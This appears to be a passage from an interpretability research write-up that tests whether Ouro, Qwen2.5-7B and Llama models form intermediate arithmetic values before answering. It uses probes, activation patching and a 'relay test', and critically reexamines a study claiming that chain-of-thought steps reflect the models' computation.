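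An ordinary transformer of the same size, without latent steps, formed every intermediate value in order, each at the token of the next input. This too was fragile, and the values were no longer readable in a five-layer version. The researchers suspect that CODI skips steps because its training compresses long written solutions into a few vectors. Latent steps are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for step-by-step calculation.

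### An undecided sum in Ouro

Looped models can use intermediate results, at least when recalling facts. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a small looped model that follows chains of memorised relations from one made-up entity to the next. Replacing the part of its state that represents the current entity with the same part from another run changed the entities that followed and the final answer. When the other run had reached the same entity by a different route and had the same relations still to follow, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

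The evidence on arithmetic is less clear. Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B word problems with the answer a + b − c. In one example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend, and uses 13, so the intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. Merin took the measurements when the answer's first digit, 4, was already in place and the model was about to write the 7.

At that point, a probe could read the last digit of a + b about 21 points more accurately than it could have from copies of the inputs alone. In a second set of problems, scored by remainders after division by 5, the margin was 22 points. One token earlier, before the answer began, the probe could not read a + b.

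The readable combination also changed with the operation. When the friend took stickers instead of giving them, a − b became the stronger signal. The test statistic was 0.63 of the signal for the needed combination, well above the required 0.30, and the result still passed after Shalev Merin removed the effects of carrying and borrowing. But the signal is small. In the addition problems, a + b accounts for only 0.6% of the variation left after removing the inputs and the answer, and a − b for 0.4%.

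Swapping the directions for a + b after each of the first three loops had little effect. The model wrote the predicted digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions for the answer.

This result is unclear by Shalev Merin's criteria. Even this small effect may not come from the sum. Swapping the directions for a − b, which these problems don't need, changed the answer more often, and the swaps didn't project out copies of the inputs. In pairs with equal answers, a single swap after the third loop produced the predicted digit only 0.3% of the time.

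Nor can the probe show that the model formed a + b on the way to the answer. If y is the answer, then

y = a + b − c, so a + b = y + c

So the decoded 60 could be a combination of the answer, 47, and a copy of the 13, even if the model computed 47 another way. Changing the operation doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because y = a − b − c also gives a − b = y + c. Nor does removing the separate effects of y and c from the activation, because a combination of the two remains.

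The timing doesn't suggest that the model computes a + b as a separate first step. After one loop, a + b and the answer are about equally readable, each 16 points above what copies would allow. After two loops, the answer is more readable, at 53 points compared with 38 for a + b. Shalev Merin also trained 18 small transformers on the same kind of calculation, and the signal for the first step never appeared before the answer became readable.

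A successful swap could have shown that the model uses y + c to get its answer, because changing a leftover value shouldn't change an answer the model has already worked out. The weak result is consistent with y + c being left over, but also with the model using the sum somewhere else or storing it along other directions.

The end of the sentence about the friend's gift is a better place to look for a running total. The model hasn't yet read the 13, so a total of 60 there could not be the answer with c added back. The operation test was unclear at that point, although it would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal. Replacing the whole state at every token after b in that sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the state at b's own token changed it in 91%. Ouro therefore gets b from b's own token, not from a running total at the end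 of the sentence, though it could still add a and b after reading the 13.

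## Two-step equations: one claim tested by two groups

In Ouro, the answer depended on the value of b at b's own token, not on a running total further along. Two groups have studied a similar question in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, asking whether it works out the first result while it reads a problem or only once it starts to write. The first group relied mostly on probes and patched only runs with written steps, while the second patched runs in which the model answered directly.

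### Probes with a 90% threshold

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's written steps (its chain of thought, or CoT) lead to its answer. The model might instead find the answer while reading the problem, then write the steps only because the format calls for them.

Their main problems look like "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?". The intermediate value b, which they call a sub-answer, is 5, and the answer is 6. All values are single digits. After three worked examples, the model copies both equations, writes b = 5, copies the equation for a again, substitutes 5 for b and gets a = 6. Eight of the nine models solved at least 99.9% of these problems this way, and the smallest solved 93%.

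They trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets. They counted a value as derived at the first token where the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

The table gives the best accuracy anywhere in the problem, before Qwen2.5-7B writes anything.

| Problem | Value that takes one calculation | Values that take two or three |
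|---|---|---|
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 | a: 36% | – |
| a = 2 + 3, b = 1 + a | a: 49% | b: 22% |
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 | b: 50% | a: 18% |
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, c = 4 + 5 | b: 48%, c: 44% | a: 17% |
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + c, c = 1 + 2 | c: 51% | b: 23%, a: 18% |

For every value that must be calculated to reach the answer, the probe's accuracy passed 90% only once the model was writing its steps. The b in the first problem needs no calculation, and the probe read it perfectly before the writing began. The other eight models showed the same pattern on the main problem, with accuracy before writing of 29–67% for b and 18–26% for the answer. In five of them, accuracy for the answer was exactly 17.8%, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models have not derived the answer when they finish reading, and that they compute b and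 then a while they write.

The probes support this well for the answer but not for b. A score of 50% is far above guessing, so the activations do hold something related to b, and a 90% threshold can miss information that is present. Shalev Merin reran the probe on Qwen2.5-7B and also used it to decode the first number in b's equation, which is printed in the problem. At the last prompt token, it decoded that number correctly 59% of the time, although a minimal-pair probe did so every time.

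A score of 50% isn't good evidence that the model has computed b, either. In the fourth problem in the table, the answer doesn't need c, and the worked examples make that clear. But before the model starts writing, c is almost as readable as b, and in the larger Qwen2.5-32B c is slightly more readable (64% versus 63%). We would expect this if the probe were drawing on a mixture of the printed numbers. Alternatively, the model may solve every equation it reads, whether or not the answer needs it.

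### Patching while the model writes its steps

To test whether the model uses the intermediate values, Kudo and colleagues replaced whole activations with those from a problem with different numbers. They did this in blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They kept the original problem's written steps fixed up to a chosen digit, let the model produce only that digit, and counted how often it matched the other problem's digit.

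When Qwen2.5-7B wrote "b = 5", the 5 depended on the copy of "b = 2 + 3" that the model had just written. Patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect. The next 5, in "a = 1 + 5", depended on "b = 5" and not on the equation before it, so the model seems to reuse its written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again. Kudo and colleagues take these results to confirm that the written steps reflect the model's computation. In models from other families, the problem weakly influenced the written value of b.

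These patches show where the written b comes from, but they can't show whether the model already had a 5 when it finished reading. Even if it did, it could get the same number again from the copied equation. In a small check by Shalev Merin on the same format, replacing whole states in the problem did not change the written b in any of 40 pairs. When the written steps omit the copied equation, the state at the end of b's equation does matter, but mostly because it holds a copy of a printed digit, as described earlier.

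The scoring also has a gap when the target is the final answer. Take the base problem a = 2 + b, b = 1 + 3, with the answer 6, and the donor a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 4, with the answer 7. A patch that carried over only the donor's b would lead to 2 + 6 = 8, and a score that looks for 7 counts this as a failure. (Kudo and colleagues also mapped how often the answer stayed the same, which can reveal that a patch had some other effect.)

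### What the probes read in direct answers

An appendix to the same paper covers direct answers, using worked examples that go straight from the problem to "a = 6". Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of problems right in this format. At positions within the problem, probes decoded b with up to 69.1% accuracy and the answer with up to 40.8%. From the start of the output line on, the best accuracies were 79.2% for b and 80.7% for the answer. No probe reached 90%, and the paper reports no patching for this format.

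Shalev Merin's rerun did not reproduce the rise from 50% to 69% for b, which seemed to suggest that the model works ahead when it cannot write steps. In the rerun, the probe decoded b in the problem with 64% accuracy when written steps followed and 63% when they did not.

Kudo and colleagues suggest that when the model fails to solve a problem, its activations probably do not represent b or the answer either. They did not compare solved and unsolved problems, but Shalev Merin did. Among problems with the same signs, the probe read b about 4 points worse before wrong answers than before right ones, though the margin of error includes zero. Across all problems, the probe read b slightly better before wrong answers (77%) than before right ones (73%), but two-thirds of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where b is easiest to read.

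### Readable at three tokens

Shalev Merin's re-test uses the main problem type, a = k ± b, b = d₁ ± d₂, where k, d₁ and d₂ are printed digits. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of 12,000 random problems correctly without written steps, a somewhat lower share than in the original study. On the problems built for the first direct-answer experiment, it got 88% right when b was a sum, 64% when b was a difference, and 38% when both equations were subtractions.

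The table compares the probe with a whole-state patch from a problem that has a different answer. Always guessing the most common value of b would be right 20% of the time. The answer position is the token just before the answer digit. In this model, that token is a space.

| Token | Probe reads b | Patch gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of b's equation | 63% | 86% |
| Last prompt token | 58% | 0% |
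| Answer position | 74% | 85% |

At the last prompt token, the probe is right 58% of the time, even though the answer doesn't depend on anything in the activation there. The middle column alone therefore isn't enough evidence that the model works out b early and keeps it until it answers.

At the other two tokens, the answer depends on the state, but not clearly on b. The equation for b ends with the digit d₂, and swapping only that digit's directions there gave the donor's answer in 83% of pairs, nearly as often as swapping the whole state did. At the answer position, the probe's best score for b comes after the last layer, where the probe also decodes the answer with 85% accuracy, so it may be recovering b from the answer and k.

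Swapping b's directions gave the donor's answer in 28% of pairs at the end of the equation and 35% at the answer position. After Shalev Merin projected out the copied digit and the answer, these rates fell to 1% and 3%. The drop proves little, because the projection left only 35–54% of b's directions, and in the small networks described earlier, a projection this severe sometimes hid a value that the network used.

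With pairs that had equal answers, the answer's directions no longer had to be removed, and 85% of b's directions remained. At the end of b's equation, these remaining directions gave the predicted answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 88% for the copied digit's directions. By the criteria set in advance, the 4% result is inconclusive. The model may use b only weakly, or the copies may have been removed imperfectly.

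### Replacing everything between the equation and the answer

The most informative experiment avoids the search for directions altogether. If the model works out b while reading and passes it on, some token after the equation should hold b until the answer position reads it. Between the equation and the answer position there are only five tokens:

```
a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1  |  ;   a   ?   a   =  |  [space]          6
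      equations       |     five tokens     |  answer position
```

In what Shalev Merin calls a relay test, all five tokens receive the donor's whole states after every layer. The equations keep their own activations, and the answer position's activations change only through what it reads from those five tokens.

Suppose the donor is a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1. Its b is 5, while the base problem's is 4, but both answers are 6. If the five tokens carry b to the answer position, the model should add the donor's 5 to the base problem's 2 and answer 7. It would also answer 7 if the tokens carried a copy of the donor's 4. If the model instead reads the digits directly from the equations, it should still answer 6.

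Shalev Merin ran the test on 1,000 pairs of problems that differ in d₁ and 1,000 that differ in d₂. In both sets, k also differs to keep the answers equal. The model answered both problems in every pair correctly. As a positive control, the same kind of patch replaced the token of the digit that differed.

| Replaced after every layer | Predicted answer, pairs differing in d₁ | Predicted answer, pairs differing in d₂ |
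|---|---|---|
| The five tokens | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The digit that differs | 90% | 88% |

The model kept its original answer in more than 99% of pairs after the five tokens were replaced. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 0.7% and 0.6%, below the 2% limit for counting a value as not carried.

So in these problems, the model doesn't carry b or a copy of either digit on its own past b's equation. The answer position must get the numbers mostly from the equations.

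A possible exception is the last token of b's equation, which is not one of the five. In pairs that differ only in d₁ and k, this token is the same digit in both problems, but it comes late enough to hold the result of b's equation. Replacing it after every layer gave the predicted answer in 6% of pairs. In some problems, the model may therefore use a value of b stored at that token, though a copy of d₁ stored there would produce the same answer.

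### The unresolved 8%

Pairs with equal answers can't be used to detect whether the replaced tokens carry a finished answer, or b together with the donor's k. After a review of a draft pointed this out, Shalev Merin repeated the test with pairs that share k but have different answers. For example, the same base problem can be paired with the donor a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1, whose answer is 7. If the replaced tokens carried b, a copied digit or a finished answer, the result would be 7. Replacing the five tokens gave the donor's answer in 8.1% of the pairs that differ in d₁ and 8.3% of those that differ in d₂. Replacing the digit itself gave the donor's answer in over 99% of pairs in both sets.

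This lies between the 2% limit and the 10% needed to count something as carried, so the result is unresolved. It is too large to be noise, since the confidence intervals run from about 6% to 11%. But if the tokens carried b alone this often, the equal-answer pairs should have shown it too. The tokens seem to carry something already tied to k, which could be either a finished answer, or b or copied digits that the model uses only with the donor's k.

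Shalev Merin then patched the tokens separately to find the source. This analysis was not part of the original plan.

| Replaced after every layer | Donor's answer, pairs differing in d₁ | Donor's answer, pairs differing in d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "=" alone | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All five | 8.1% | 8.3% |

Most of the effect comes from "=", the last token before the answer position, and it appears in the later layers. Replacing all five tokens after a single layer had almost no effect at the layers tested up to 16, but gave the donor's answer in 2–4% of pairs after layers 20, 22 and 23 of 28. Perhaps the model sometimes begins to prepare the answer at "=", where a digit could come next in text without spaces.

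Kudo and colleagues claim that models don't derive answers while reading. Whether a partly formed answer at "=" counts against this claim depends on where reading ends. It fits the claim if the whole line that the model completes, "a = 6", is part of the output. In the plan, Shalev Merin had counted "=" as coming before the answer.

### The last few layers

The relay test can't show what happens at the answer position, where the model could still compute b first and then a. Patching after one layer at a time shows when the numbers reach that position. The table shows how often the model gives the predicted answer after each patch. The first figure in each cell is for pairs that differ in d₁, and the second is for pairs that differ in d₂. The two problems in each pair have the same answer.

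| Patch after layer | The digit that differs | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% / 87% | 0% / 2% |
| 20 | 79% / 61% | 3% / 19% |
| 22 | 70% / 40% | 6% / 26% |
| 23 | 2% / 1% | 5% / 9% |
| 24 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Changing a digit's state after layer 22 still changes many answers, but changing it after layer 23 hardly ever does. Much of the information therefore moves out of the digit positions at layer 23, with five layers remaining. By then the answer position holds nearly all the information needed for the answer. In pairs with different answers, replacing the state at this position after layer 23 gave the donor's answer in 76% and 95% of cases. The probe's accuracy for the answer at this position also rises late, from 42% after layer 20 to 77% after layer 24.

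The 26% in the last column is the best sign of a brief intermediate value. After layer 22, the donor's state at the answer position sometimes supplies a value that the model combines with the base problem's k. This value could be b, present for a few layers before the model adds k, or it could equally be a copy of d₂ that arrived before the other numbers. The much lower figure for d₁ (6%) fits the copy better, because a finished b would depend on both digits, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

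Shalev Merin also points out that a late reading of the digits fits a memorised lookup, in which the model goes straight from k, d₁ and d₂ to the answer. This is plausible for such small problems, since three digits form at most 1,000 combinations and the two signs only four. A model could learn many of the answers from ordinary text, where short sums are common. By contrast, the unwritten country in the question about capitals is present at the city's token from layer 4 on, so the same model forms some intermediate values early.

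### How far the result reaches

The relay test covers one of the nine models Kudo and colleagues probed and one of their five types of problem. The digits d₁ and d₂ sum to at most 7, and d₂ is never larger than d₁. The test also leaves out every problem the model gets wrong, which is probably a large share when both equations subtract. The model might behave differently with larger numbers, because a lookup would be harder to memorise and an intermediate value more useful.

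Mamidanna and colleagues provide evidence from other models. Their stripped-down Llama-3-8B could add three numbers without exchanging information between tokens in the first 15 layers. They also tested subtraction and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of each full model's correct answers remain correct in the stripped-down version.

| Problem | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
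| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |

The one poor result is on problems that even the full Llama-3-8B solves only 29.6% of the time. These experiments use numbers up to 100, and they also indicate that the last token can do the whole calculation late. But they show what the models can do after researchers remove the other routes, while Shalev Merin's patches test which tokens an otherwise intact model uses. A relay test on the Llama models, with pairs that share an answer and pairs that do not, would show whether the last token normally does the whole calculation late in these models too.
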